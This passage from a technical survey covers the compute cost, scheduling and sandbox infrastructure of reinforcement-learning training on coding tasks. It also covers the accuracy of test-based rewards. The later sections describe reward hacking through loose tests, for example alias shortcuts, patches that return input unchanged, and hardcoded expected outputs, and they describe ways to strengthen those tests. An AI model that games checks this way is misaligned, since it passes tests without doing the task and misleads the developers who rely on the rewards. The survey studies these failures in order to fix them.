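None of these measurements includes the work of creating the tasks, which means writing the instructions, building the environment and preparing the tests before the first rollout. The effort varies greatly. Software-repair tasks can reuse a project's existing tests, and a language model can generate terminal tasks, but the customer-service tasks in τ-bench took considerable human work.

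How much this expense matters depends on how often training reuses each task. In one of the Qwen3 runs by Chen and colleagues, 256 GPUs delivered 1.95 usable rollouts per second, or 131 GPU-seconds per rollout. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a rollout costs about 9 cents, and a group of 16 attempts at one task costs about $1.46. If an expert charges $500 to write a task and its tests, the computing would cost as much as the writing only after about 340 such groups.

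Few training runs repeat their tasks that often. Zhou and colleagues report that the training of one large model they studied took less than one full pass through its data. Expert-written tasks at that price would therefore cost far more than generation and scoring combined, unless the developer reused them in many runs. That cost is one reason to collect tests from existing projects or have a language model write them.

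The balance changes when models are larger and rollouts are longer. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and sells them to AI developers, argued in 2025 that cheap tasks become a false economy as developers spend more on computing for each one. A weak test then wastes more money on computing than it saved in preparation. Mechanize benefits commercially if developers accept this argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. A $500 task that teaches the policy twice as much is worth its price if a developer spends $1,000 on training with it, but not if the developer spends $1.46.

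The experiment by Ivison and colleagues supports part of the argument, since their model learned more from repaired tasks than from the originals. But a language model made the repairs, so the result is not evidence for the more expensive human work that Mechanize sells.

### Where the claim holds

For tasks scored on ordinary processors, a simple calculation gives the point at which scoring costs as much as the trainer:

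core-seconds per rollout = GPU-seconds per rollout × (price of a GPU ÷ price of a core)

The GPU-seconds include the time to generate the rollout and learn from it. At $2.50 for a GPU and $0.04 for a core, a GPU costs 62.5 times as much as a core. The table applies this ratio to three runs, using the assumed trainer of 128 GPUs for the CUDA job. The last column converts the core-seconds into minutes of work on four cores.

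| Run | GPU-seconds per rollout | Core-seconds for equal cost | Minutes on four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA job (Zhu and colleagues) | 37.5 | 2,300 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, software repair (Gao and colleagues) | 91.5 | 5,700 | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B, software repair (Chen and colleagues) | 131 | 8,200 | 34 |

Most competition programming problems fall far below these thresholds. A correct program usually finishes each test in a fraction of a second. Even a program that never stops uses only 490 core-seconds on an average problem in Apple's dataset. Matching an answer to a stored number takes almost no compute. For these tasks, scoring takes less compute than generating unless the model is very small or its answers are very short.

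Some software projects need half an hour on four cores to compile and run all their tests. If the verifier rebuilds such a project for every rollout, scoring can cost as much as training a model with 235 billion parameters. Scoring can also cost nearly as much as running the trainer when every program needs its own GPU, as in the CUDA job. For model judges, we compare the tokens used for scoring with those used for the answer, and several long verdicts on a short answer can take more computing than generating it.

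Reserving machines for the peak lowers all three thresholds. If the developer pays for five times the average number of cores, scoring costs as much as the trainer when it takes two minutes on four cores for the CUDA job, or about seven minutes for the largest model, and many ordinary test suites take that long.

The total is higher if it includes the environment as well as final scoring, because a sandbox occupies memory and processor capacity even while the model is generating its next action. In the run by Gao and colleagues, rollouts took at most 282 seconds of the 366-second step. A sandbox that reserved four cores throughout the rollouts would use about 1,100 core-seconds, which would cost 20% as much as the GPUs even if the agent never ran a command. An agent that works for an hour holds its sandbox for an hour, though the reserved cores may be idle for much of that time.

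## How training systems reduce the cost of execution

Idle machines account for much of the cost of scoring, so developers can cut that cost substantially without running less code. The first systems for RLVR left both the trainer and the scoring machines idle for part of every step. According to Zhu and colleagues, open-source frameworks such as verl and OpenRLHF waited until the policy had finished every rollout in a batch, then scored them all together.

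### Scoring each rollout as it finishes

Suppose a batch has four rollouts, which end after 60, 100, 140 and 300 seconds. Scoring takes 50 seconds per rollout, and there are two scoring workers, each of which handles one rollout at a time. The update takes 200 seconds. In the early design, the step goes like this:

| Time (seconds) | Trainer's GPUs | Scoring workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–300 | Generating, with fewer rollouts left as time passes | Idle |
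| 300–400 | Idle | Scoring two rollouts at a time |
| 400–600 | Updating the policy | Idle |

The GPUs wait 100 seconds for rewards, and the two workers are idle for 500 of the step's 600 seconds. If the system scores each rollout as soon as it ends, one worker can finish scoring the first three by 210 seconds and the last by 350. The step then takes 550 seconds and needs only one worker.

ByteDance and other developers now score rollouts with a separate service. When a rollout ends, a function extracts the code and sends it to the service while the trainer keeps generating the other rollouts. The service has its own machines, so compiling doesn't compete with generation for processors, and developers can add CPUs without adding GPUs. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, describes a similar design in which generation, scoring and updates run at the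 same time.

### How DistRS decides which requests can wait

A service that starts every request immediately needs enough workers for the busiest moment. ByteDance's CUDA job needs more than five times as many workers at that moment as it does on average. DistRS, the service that Zhu and colleagues built, needs fewer workers because it lets most requests wait.

Requests reach the service one at a time, but the trainer cannot begin the update until it has rewards for the whole batch. Some newer systems update the policy on part of a batch, but GRPO still needs every reward in a group before it can calculate an advantage. Most rewards therefore gain nothing by arriving early. Zhu and colleagues define two times:

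earliest finish of a request = time its rollout ends + running times of all its scoring stages

earliest finish of the batch = latest of the requests' earliest finishes

In the example above, the requests could finish at 110, 150, 190 and 350 seconds, so the batch could finish at 350. Only the last request is urgent, because the others can wait for a worker as long as they finish by 350 seconds.

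DistRS looks for the cheapest set of workers that delays the batch by no more than a few seconds. No formula gives the delay for a particular number of workers, so it runs a simulation using the arrival and running times from the previous batch. Arrivals follow nearly the same pattern from one step to the next because the lengths of the policy's answers change slowly. The search has three steps:

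1. Give each stage as many workers as there are requests, so that nothing waits.
2. Take the stage with the most expensive workers, which in the CUDA job is the one that uses GPUs. Find the smallest number that keeps the simulated delay within the limit, halving the range of possible numbers each time.
3. Keep that number and repeat the search for the next most expensive stage.

For a batch of 2,048, this takes 11 simulations per stage. The whole search takes about two seconds even with 16,000 requests. But it fixes the number of GPUs before the number of CPU workers, so it can miss a cheaper mix in which one more GPU would save many CPU workers.

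A small example shows where this method can fail. Five requests arrive at a service with one stage, and the developer allows no delay. All times are in seconds.

| Request | Arrives | Expected running time | Earliest finish | Start with two workers | Finish with two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 45 | 30 | 75 | 50 | 80 |
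| E | 90 | 30 | 120 | 90 | 120 |

The batch cannot finish before 120 seconds because of request E. One worker would finish at 170 seconds, while two would finish at 120, even though requests C and D have to wait. The simulation therefore returns two as the recommended number of workers.

Now suppose that C contains an endless loop and runs until it hits the 90-second time limit. With two workers, it starts at 40 seconds and stops at 130, which delays the whole batch by 10 seconds. With three workers, it starts at 20 seconds and stops at 110, and the batch finishes on time. The service can't predict which programs will run to the limit, so it can't choose to start them earlier.

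DistRS therefore makes a further calculation for every request that has to wait in the simulation:

latest finish = current time + time limits of the remaining stages

If the latest possible finish is after the batch's deadline, DistRS tries a larger number of workers. In the example, C could finish as late as 130 seconds and D as late as 140, so DistRS chooses three workers. The CUDA job allows 120 seconds for compiling and 60 for running, so a program can wait to compile only if the batch has at least three minutes left. When Zhu and colleagues tested a single job, relying on past running times alone delayed each batch by 14.3 seconds on average. With the extra rule, the delay fell to 2.1 seconds, and the service needed only slightly more GPUs.

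Several training jobs can share the service, and their quiet periods seldom coincide. DistRS first serves requests from the batch with the earliest expected finish, a policy called earliest batch first. If one job's batch could finish at 300 seconds and another's at 400, a free worker takes a waiting request from the first job, even if the second job's requests arrived sooner. Zhu and colleagues compared this policy with serving requests in order of arrival, using two batches that started 100 seconds apart. Earliest batch first needed about two-thirds as many GPUs to keep the delay to a few seconds.

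They then ran six jobs at once, all based on the recorded CUDA run but with different starting times. The comparison system gave each job enough workers of its own to start every request immediately.

| Trainer's arrangement | Reduction in scoring GPU time | Reduction in scoring CPU time | Average delay per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and updates take turns on the same GPUs | 3.79 times | 1.98 times | 0.62 seconds |
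| Generation and updates use separate GPUs | 3.49 times | 2.16 times | 0.85 seconds |

The largest savings, 3.79 times for GPUs and 2.16 times for CPUs, therefore come from different arrangements. The savings also depend on the comparison, since a developer whose jobs already share workers would save less, and six copies of one job are easier to plan for than a mixture of tasks.

The savings are still large enough to change the cost comparison for the CUDA job. At the prices assumed earlier, machines reserved for the peak cost $54 per step, about as much as the trainer. Dividing the GPU part by 3.79 and the CPU part by 1.98 reduces the $54 to about $20. The true figure may be lower, because the comparison system already released its machines between batches, but it can't fall below the $10 cost of the machines in use.

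### Serverless scoring

A test runner or a model judge with fixed parameters doesn't need to keep any data between requests, so any copy can score any rollout. It therefore suits serverless computing, where a cloud platform assigns a machine when a request arrives and takes it back afterwards, so the developer no longer has to reserve machines for the judge.

Gao and colleagues tested this in ROLLART, Alibaba's training system, with three mathematics jobs running at once on 16 GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter judge checked the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter policy. In both versions of the test, eight GPUs updated the policy:

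| Where the judge runs | GPUs generating rollouts | GPUs reserved for the judge | Utilisation of the judge's GPUs | Rollout time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local GPUs | 4 | 4 | 6% | 158 seconds |
| Serverless platform | 8 | 0 | 88% | 77 seconds |

Freeing the four GPUs that the judge had occupied doubled the number generating rollouts, which should by itself cut rollout time from 158 seconds to about 79. That could account for the whole gain, so the shorter rollout time doesn't show that scoring became faster. The serverless version also used extra GPUs on the platform, but probably not many, since four GPUs at 6% utilisation do about as much work as a quarter of one fully used GPU. Sending a rollout to the judge over the network took 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most.

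In a broader test, Gao and colleagues made three changes to a basic system: serverless scoring, scoring during the rollouts, and environments that run independently of one another. Throughput rose to between 1.4 and 2.4 times its previous level, but the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

An agent's sandbox can't run this way because it holds the agent's files and running programs. It has to exist until the rollout ends and, for a terminal task, until the final check has run in it. Developers can still share the processors it runs on. *ARL-Tangram* (2026) describes a system that assigns CPUs and judge GPUs to individual actions, across several training jobs, instead of reserving them for whole rollouts.

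### Starting and resetting sandboxes

Preparing a sandbox can take much longer than scoring. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on software repair using Docker, the most widely used container software. With a 3-billion-parameter model, preparing each sandbox took 89 seconds on average, and scoring took 15.

Setting up and clearing away a sandbox takes time. The machine first downloads a container image, which holds the project and everything it depends on. For the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the images average 1.2 gigabytes, and hundreds of simultaneous downloads can saturate a network. The machine then unpacks the files, isolates the sandbox from other programs and starts it, which takes processor time and disk capacity. After the rollout, the system resets the sandbox for another rollout or deletes it.

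At Alibaba, start-up failures affected about one training step in ten, and these delays sometimes reached hundreds of seconds. Gao and colleagues mostly solved the problem by caching the images close to the machines, after which more than 99.99% of sandboxes started within a minute.

Even with a cache, a training system still has to create sandboxes. SWE-MiniSandbox avoids much of that work by giving each rollout a private folder instead of a container. Linux's chroot command makes that folder appear to be the whole file system. The folder holds a copy of the project and a Python virtual environment, a set of installed packages that takes up about 100 megabytes. The system unpacks both from compressed archives and limits how many it unpacks at once to avoid overloading the disk.

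*NitroBox* describes a system that runs sandboxes without the central program Docker uses to manage containers. The sandboxes start and reset independently, and they share files until one makes a change. The system also leaves out features that training doesn't need, such as support for several customers on one machine.

*Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) keeps ordinary containers but changes how the training system communicates with them. It uses Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across many machines, to create and delete sandboxes, but sends commands directly to a small server inside each sandbox. Orchard adds this server when the sandbox starts, so developers can use existing images without rebuilding them.

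| System | Start-up | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-MiniSandbox | 24 seconds, compared with 89 for Docker | Average rollout 273 seconds, compared with 367 |
| NitroBox | 10.6 times as fast as Docker | Reset 24.6 times as fast, deletion 19.1 times; training 28.4 hours, compared with 40.6 |
| Orchard | 11.75 seconds on average with 1,000 sandboxes | 0.28 seconds per command, compared with 0.75 for E2B and 2.05 for Modal |

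These figures come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. NitroBox has the clearest effect on a complete training run. That run used a 32-billion-parameter model and 32 sandboxes at once, and it reached the same pass rate as with Docker. If the whole saving came from creating, resetting and deleting sandboxes faster, those operations must have taken about 13 of the original 40.6 hours.

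SWE-MiniSandbox loses its advantage over Docker when a machine is overloaded. With 128 sandboxes on one machine, preparation took 20 seconds, compared with 87 for Docker. With 256, preparation took 116 seconds, compared with 124 for Docker, and the average rollout took 551 seconds, two minutes longer than with Docker. Spreading the 256 sandboxes over two machines reduced preparation to 21 seconds.

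It also isolates code less strongly than a container. Yuan and colleagues consider it less suitable for untrusted or malicious code, though running untrusted code is the main reason for using a sandbox. It works best for Python projects that need no special setup. In one collection of 50,000 tasks, about 20,000 worked with the default installation commands, and the researchers left the others out of training.

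Peng and colleagues' test of 1,000 sandboxes measures starting speed more than capacity. Every sandbox started, ran four commands and shut down without a failure, all within 26 seconds. The images were already on the machines, so the 26 seconds exclude download time. Each sandbox was allowed two processor cores, but the cluster had only 256, so a thousand sandboxes running heavy test suites would have needed about eight times as many.

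They also compared prices for running 128 sandboxes for 240 hours. Orchard would cost an estimated $3,362 on rented machines, compared with $7,078 from the hosted services E2B and Daytona and $10,305 from Modal. The estimate falls to $673 on spot machines, which cloud providers can take back at short notice. With Orchard, however, the developer has to operate the cluster, which a hosted service does for its customers.

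The price of sandboxes matters more as their number grows. A thousand sandboxes would cost $335 an hour at Modal's price or $109 with Orchard on ordinary rented machines. Renting 256 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each costs $640 an hour, so the sandboxes could add 52% to that bill with Modal or 17% with Orchard.

#### Preparing sandboxes in advance

Another way to avoid a slow start is to have sandboxes running before the policy needs them. Agent Sandbox, an open-source Kubernetes project, keeps a "warm pool" of these. According to its documentation page *NVIDIA NeMo Gym Sandbox Provider*, a rollout can usually claim one in less than a second. Waiting sandboxes still occupy memory, and each is useful only if it contains the right project, so a pool is less practical when training uses thousands of different images.

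GRPO's repeated attempts offer a way around this, since every attempt at a task begins from the same state. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that prepares one sandbox and then copies its files and running programs for each attempt. The benefit depends on how long the GPUs would otherwise wait. For a system that creates all its sandboxes before generation begins, the paper gives this formula:

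share of time GPUs are working = (generation + update) ÷ (sandbox creation + generation + update)

The GPUs would be working 84% of the time with the timings from Gao and colleagues' software-repair run. Reducing start-up from 55 seconds to 5 would raise the share to 98%. The formula leaves out the run's other delays.

Systems can also reuse a sandbox after scoring. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that records the state scoring will change and restores it afterwards.

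#### Limits on the number of sandboxes

Faster software doesn't help if a provider won't start more sandboxes. Chen and colleagues tried to run 960 rollouts concurrently and exceeded the limit on their Modal account. They dropped to 96 rollouts, and later stages used at most 256 and 360. They identified the cause only after the run, working with Modal.

They had similar trouble with a second provider, Prime Intellect, whose sandbox service was still in beta. Abandoned sandboxes used up their quota, and other runs failed because credit or machines ran out. The errors usually appeared late in a run, although the software could have detected many of them before the run began.

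Companies with their own infrastructure report much larger numbers. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of sandboxes a day to train agents. gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself, so untrusted code has little direct contact with the host machine. Some programs could behave differently under gVisor, and a test that fails only inside the sandbox would be a false reject. The Tencent engineers compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times and fixed problems that appeared in real workloads.

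Kim and Moritz (2026) claim in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* that an experimental system can start 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of machines. They work for Google and Anyscale, which developed the system.

### What overlapping hides

Scoring programs during the rollouts shortens a training step without reducing the amount of scoring. The CUDA job estimated earlier has 900 compile workers and 72 GPUs. If scoring began only after the last rollout, the workers would compile the 2,048 programs in three rounds of 50 seconds, and the GPUs would finish running them after 164 seconds. If scoring happens during the rollouts, the trainer waits only 54 seconds after the last rollout, the time needed to score the last program.

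At the prices assumed earlier, those 110 seconds are worth about $10 of the trainer's time per step. Running the scoring machines still costs another $10. Scoring appears to shrink by two-thirds if we look only at the length of the step, but the scoring machines do the same work as before.

Overlapping scoring with the rollouts can even make scoring more expensive if the developer reserves the machines. Workers that score during the rollouts have to be ready from the first arrival to the last, about 300 seconds in the CUDA job, while workers that score everything at the end are busy for 164 seconds and could do other work before then. Letting requests wait, as DistRS does, avoids much of this extra cost because the service needs fewer workers.

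The trainer can avoid the last 54 seconds by updating the policy on earlier rollouts while the service scores new ones. Some of the training data then comes from an older version of the policy. Gao and colleagues set a limit of one version old. Raising the limit made steps up to 1.22 times as fast, but with a limit of two versions, the model took slightly longer to reach its target score.

Other ways to save time increase the amount of execution. Slow rollouts can delay a whole batch, so some systems start more than they need and stop the rest once they have enough. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast in tests by Gao and colleagues, but in one run by Chen and colleagues, the system discarded 60% of the rollouts it started.

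A system can instead pause slow rollouts and finish them in a later batch. Chen and colleagues also tried this, which required keeping each agent's sandbox, with its half-finished edits, until the rollout resumed. If the sandbox failed in the meantime, they had to count the rollout as a failure.

To reduce execution itself, the system has to start fewer rollouts. Peng and colleagues use Balanced Adaptive Rollout, which generates and scores a few rollouts at a time. It stops once it can form a group with a suitable mixture of successes and failures, or when it reaches a maximum number of rollouts. This avoids running a full set of rollouts on a task that needs only a few, but the system has to score each batch before it can decide whether to start another, so slow scoring would delay the rollouts.

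## Where tests accept wrong programs and reject right ones

Faster sandboxes and better scheduling make tests cheaper to run but don't make their verdicts more accurate. A wrong program can pass every test because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. The following Python function is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
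        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and its four tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [5], [−4, 7] and [0, 0]. One function starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It returns 3, 5, 7 and 0, so it passes every test and earns the full reward. But given [−4, −2], it returns 0 instead of −2, because no negative number can replace the initial 0.

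A fifth test would catch this mistake but could miss others. Someone could write a program that passes any finite set of tests by storing the expected outputs and returning nonsense for all other inputs. Testing every input is possible only when there are few of them. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion inputs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

Adding random tests may not help much either. If each test is a list of ten random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, only about one list in a thousand has all negative numbers. A hundred such tests would expose the mistake in `largest` about 9% of the time.

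### How many rewards are wrong

The share of rewards that go to wrong programs depends on the policy as well as the tests. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, and the policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct. The tests accept 90 of the correct programs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. A third of the 135 rewarded programs are therefore wrong, although the tests misjudge only 5.5% of all the programs. In general:

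wrong share of rewards = (1 − p) × a ÷ [(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − r)]

Here p is the share of programs that are correct, a is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and r is the share of correct programs that the tests reject. In the table, a and r stay fixed and only the number of correct programs changes.

| Correct programs out of 1,000 | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Rewarded programs that are wrong | Unrewarded programs that are correct |
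|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 0.6% | 49% |

When half the programs are correct, only about one reward in 19 goes to a wrong program. False accepts therefore matter most on tasks the policy rarely solves, and false rejects on tasks it usually solves.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real programs in *HARDTESTGEN*. They ran programs from several models on the tests in the TACO dataset and compared the results with official verdicts. Of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that the tests accepted, 96% were correct on the easiest problems but only 18% on the hardest. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, the figure on the hardest problems was 63%.

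Models also make different kinds of mistakes than people do, so the proportion of correct programs probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Among the wrong programs, 30% of the models' failed because they were too slow, compared with 15% of people's. TACO's tests, which a language model wrote out directly, are mostly too small to expose slow programs.

### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers documented false accepts before the term RLVR existed. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe a system DeepMind built to solve programming competition problems. For each dataset, they chose 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program per problem by hand.

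| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong (%) | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 30 | – |
| APPS | 21 | 60 | 70 |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62 | 88 |
| CodeContests, after extra tests | 204 | 4 | 46 |

To produce the extra tests, the researchers changed existing inputs at random, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems with too few tests.

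The drop from 62% to 4% is large, but the 4% is only two programs out of 50, and it was measured on the validation problems. The training problems had about half as many tests each, and the researchers did not remove any for having too few. The high starting figures are also partly due to a weak policy. On CodeContests, the model made a million attempts at each problem, which gave it many chances to write a wrong program that happened to pass.

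*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which adds generated inputs to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. According to the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), EvalPlus expanded the tests 81-fold, and the models' measured success rates fell by 13.6–15.3% on average.

False accepts remain common in the data used to train software agents. In *Arctic-SWE*, a project led by the data company Snowflake, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 21,099 software-repair tasks from three public training sets. They first ran each task's tests on the original code and on the reference patch. This excluded 3,238 tasks, about half of them because the reference patch failed its own tests. The other 17,861 met the usual standard for a training task, since their tests failed before the fix and passed after it.

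That standard involves only two versions of the code, so it can't show how the tests treat any other patch. To find out, Liu and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, the issue, the reference patch, the tests and a shell. The model wrote two kinds of patch and ran them through the same scoring program that training uses:

- A plausible wrong patch might fix only the example in the issue or take a shortcut. If it earned full reward, the model labelled the tests too loose.
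- A correct patch might solve the problem differently from the reference. If it earned nothing, the model labelled the tests too strict.

The tests were too loose in 30.0% of the tasks and too strict in 17.6%.

| Training set | Tasks judged | Tests too loose (%) | Tests too strict (%) | Tasks kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 28.1 | 8.0 | 59.3 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 21.8 | 23.1 | 33.5 |
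| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 35.5 | 18.1 | 40.3 |
| All | 17,861 | 30.0 | 17.6 | 42.0 |

Most of the remaining rejected tasks had tests that checked something other than the issue, or a reference patch that did not fully fix the problem.

One task was to rename a class in a hardware-design library from EnumMeta to EnumType. The model instead added a single line that made EnumType an alias for EnumMeta, and this patch passed all 20 tests. In another task, the image library Pillow crashed when inverting a black-and-white image. The only test that determined the reward called the function but ignored its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

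The 30% can't replace the 5% in the earlier calculation, because the 30% is a share of tasks and the 5% is a share of wrong programs. A task counts as too loose if one wrong patch passes, even if its tests catch most others. The audit could also miss a loose task if the model fails to find a shortcut that a policy would find over many rollouts. It relies on the model to judge correctly which patches are wrong and to report accurately what happened when it ran them. Liu and colleagues did not rerun the patches to check.

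The three training sets had already been through quality checks, but these were mostly meant to catch tests that required too much. A reviewer can often find such a test by comparing it with the issue. To find a test that requires too little, someone usually has to think of a wrong patch and run it. In Scale-SWE, a language model wrote each issue from the tests, so the issues seldom left out what the tests required. Only 12% of the tasks kept from that set needed a rewritten issue, compared with 27% for SWE-rebench V2, but Scale-SWE had the highest share of tests that required too little.

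### Correct programs that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers use to measure software agents. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because of that selection, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but it would be about 16% even if the other 362 problems were sound. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the harder SWE-bench Pro were broken.

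These are benchmarks, but developers build training sets in much the same way. The 17.6% that Liu and colleagues report is direct evidence that the problem also affects training.

A common reason tests reject correct programs is that they are tied to a particular implementation. In one Microsoft Azure tool, an issue reported that the help text left out an available option. The reference patch added the option, but it also changed the function that prints the help text to return the text instead, and the test checked the returned value. A patch that only added the option to the printed text fixed the reported problem but earned no reward.

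Other tests check a reasonable requirement that the issue doesn't mention. Cookiecutter, a program that creates new software projects from templates, sometimes deleted a user's existing files when a hook script failed. The issue described only that case, but two of the three new tests required the files to survive another kind of failure. A patch that fixed exactly what the issue described passed one of the three tests.

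The two faults need different repairs. Liu and colleagues had the model add the missing requirement to Cookiecutter's issue, since a user would reasonably expect that behaviour. They rejected the Azure task because adding its requirement to the issue would have told the agent to copy one developer's implementation. They rewrote 1,233 issues in total. No second model or person reviewed the new wording, so some rewritten issues may reveal part of the solution.

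Unstable tests can also reject correct code. A test may fail occasionally because it depends on the date, a network connection or the order in which programs run. These rare failures add up in a large suite. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, the suite will reject a correct patch 18% of the time. A faulty sandbox, like those in the terminal tasks described earlier, can also make correct code fail.

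In competition programming, correct programs also fail if a problem has several valid outputs but no checker to recognise them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of Codeforces problems have more than one valid output. In their own dataset, He and colleagues found that 25.4% of the problems needed special code to compare outputs.

### Strengthening the tests

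Developers can make a test suite stricter by adding inputs that expose more mistakes. One way to find them is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to correct code and runs the tests on each altered version. A correct version of `largest` would start with the first number in the list instead of 0. If a mutation changes that starting value to 0, the altered version still passes all four tests, so the developer learns that the tests need a list of negative numbers.

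He et al. aimed their inputs at likely mistakes instead of mutating correct programs. They asked GPT-4o to describe wrong or inefficient solutions to each problem, work out when these would fail, and write programs that generate inputs to trigger those failures. For example, a problem might ask for the total distance from every node in a tree to its root. A simple solution walks from each node to the root separately. Random trees are usually shallow, so with 100,000 nodes this takes about a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion, and the program exceeds the time limit.

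Their method, HardTestGen, combines these targeted inputs with small inputs that the model writes directly and larger random ones from generator programs. It then runs up to eight human-written solutions to obtain the expected outputs. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it keeps the inputs on which they agree, along with the outputs.

The table shows how different sets of tests judged programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over four difficulty levels. Each of the last two sets adds inputs to the set in the row above.

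| Tests | Accepted programs that were correct (%) | The same, hardest problems only (%) | Correct programs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 | 17.8 | 79.0 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 | 10.8 | 86.0 |
| HardTestGen, small inputs only | 42.4 | 8.0 | 92.3 |
| Plus random inputs from generators | 64.7 | 47.7 | 92.0 |
| Plus inputs aimed at likely mistakes | 79.2 | 55.9 | 91.7 |

Generator programs helped most on the hardest problems, probably because they can produce inputs large enough to expose slow solutions. The targeted inputs added another 14.5 points on average, while the share of correct programs accepted hardly fell. But even with all the inputs, 44% of the programs accepted on the hardest problems were wrong.

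*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that models have trouble writing tests that expose difficult mistakes, and do much worse than human experts. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 52.2 at writing tests to catch programs that give wrong answers, but only 21.2 at writing tests to catch programs that exceed the time limit.

CodeContests+ addresses both invalid test inputs and tests that miss mistakes. For each problem, Wang and colleagues had one language model write a generator for test inputs and another write a validator, which checks that every input follows the problem's rules. If an input breaks a rule, the validator's message goes back to the first model, which corrects the generator. A third program checks the outputs. The researchers evaluated the tests on 1.72 million past submissions with known verdicts. Nearly twice as many problems as in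 the original CodeContests had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones.

For software repair, Liu and colleagues had the model strengthen the loose tests it had found. It could add tests or tighten existing ones, as long as the reference patch still passed and the original code still failed. One existing test contained the Python statement `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`. Python treats the 1 as an error message, so the statement passes for any non-empty list, although it appears to check that the list has one item. The model replaced it with a comparison against the exact expected contents. It strengthened 4,909 of the 5,351 loose suites, or 91.7%.

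#### Effects on trained models

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of problems on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The 3.6-point gap is larger than the roughly two-point variation they saw between runs of the same recipe, but it comes from only one run with each set of tests.

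On the training tasks, the model trained with the original tests appeared to do better. By step 250 it had passed 40.9% of them in all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger tests. Snowflake attributes the gap to wrong fixes that the original tests accepted. Those fixes probably explain some of it, but the two models had also learned from different rewards. Measuring the effect of the tests alone would require scoring the same patches with both sets.

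Filtering the tasks also helped. Snowflake reports that a model trained on the 7,500 tasks that passed the audit outscored one trained on 7,500 tasks that mostly had not, by 1.3 to 7.5 points across all five checkpoints. This experiment is weaker evidence about loose tests in particular, because the filter also removed strict tests and faulty reference patches, and some of the issues had been rewritten.

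The results for competition programming point the same way but are weaker. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, using either TACO's tests or their own. On 105 benchmark problems, the model solved 38.5% at the first attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones. These differences are only one to three problems. Given ten attempts, the model solved 57.1% after training with TACO's tests and 64.8% with the new ones, a wider gap.

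Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model and reported gains of 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. But they had limited the new dataset to problems with accurate tests, so the gains may come partly from the choice of problems.

### Errors that generated tests introduce

The extra tests in CodeContests reduced false accepts but caused many false rejects. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on 1.18 million of these tests and found that only 67.1% followed the problems' rules. A random change to an input can easily break a rule. For example, if a network must have no loops, changing one connection may create one. A correct program doesn't have to handle such an input, so it may crash or print something meaningless.

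They found over 4,000 problems, out of 10,166, whose tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. The causes were invalid inputs and missing checkers for problems with several valid outputs. He and colleagues found far fewer false rejects in their sample of 800 Codeforces problems, where tests from the same dataset accepted 86% of correct human submissions on average. The papers used different problems and may have compared outputs differently. If He and colleagues applied their comparison code to these tests, it would have prevented many of the false rejects.

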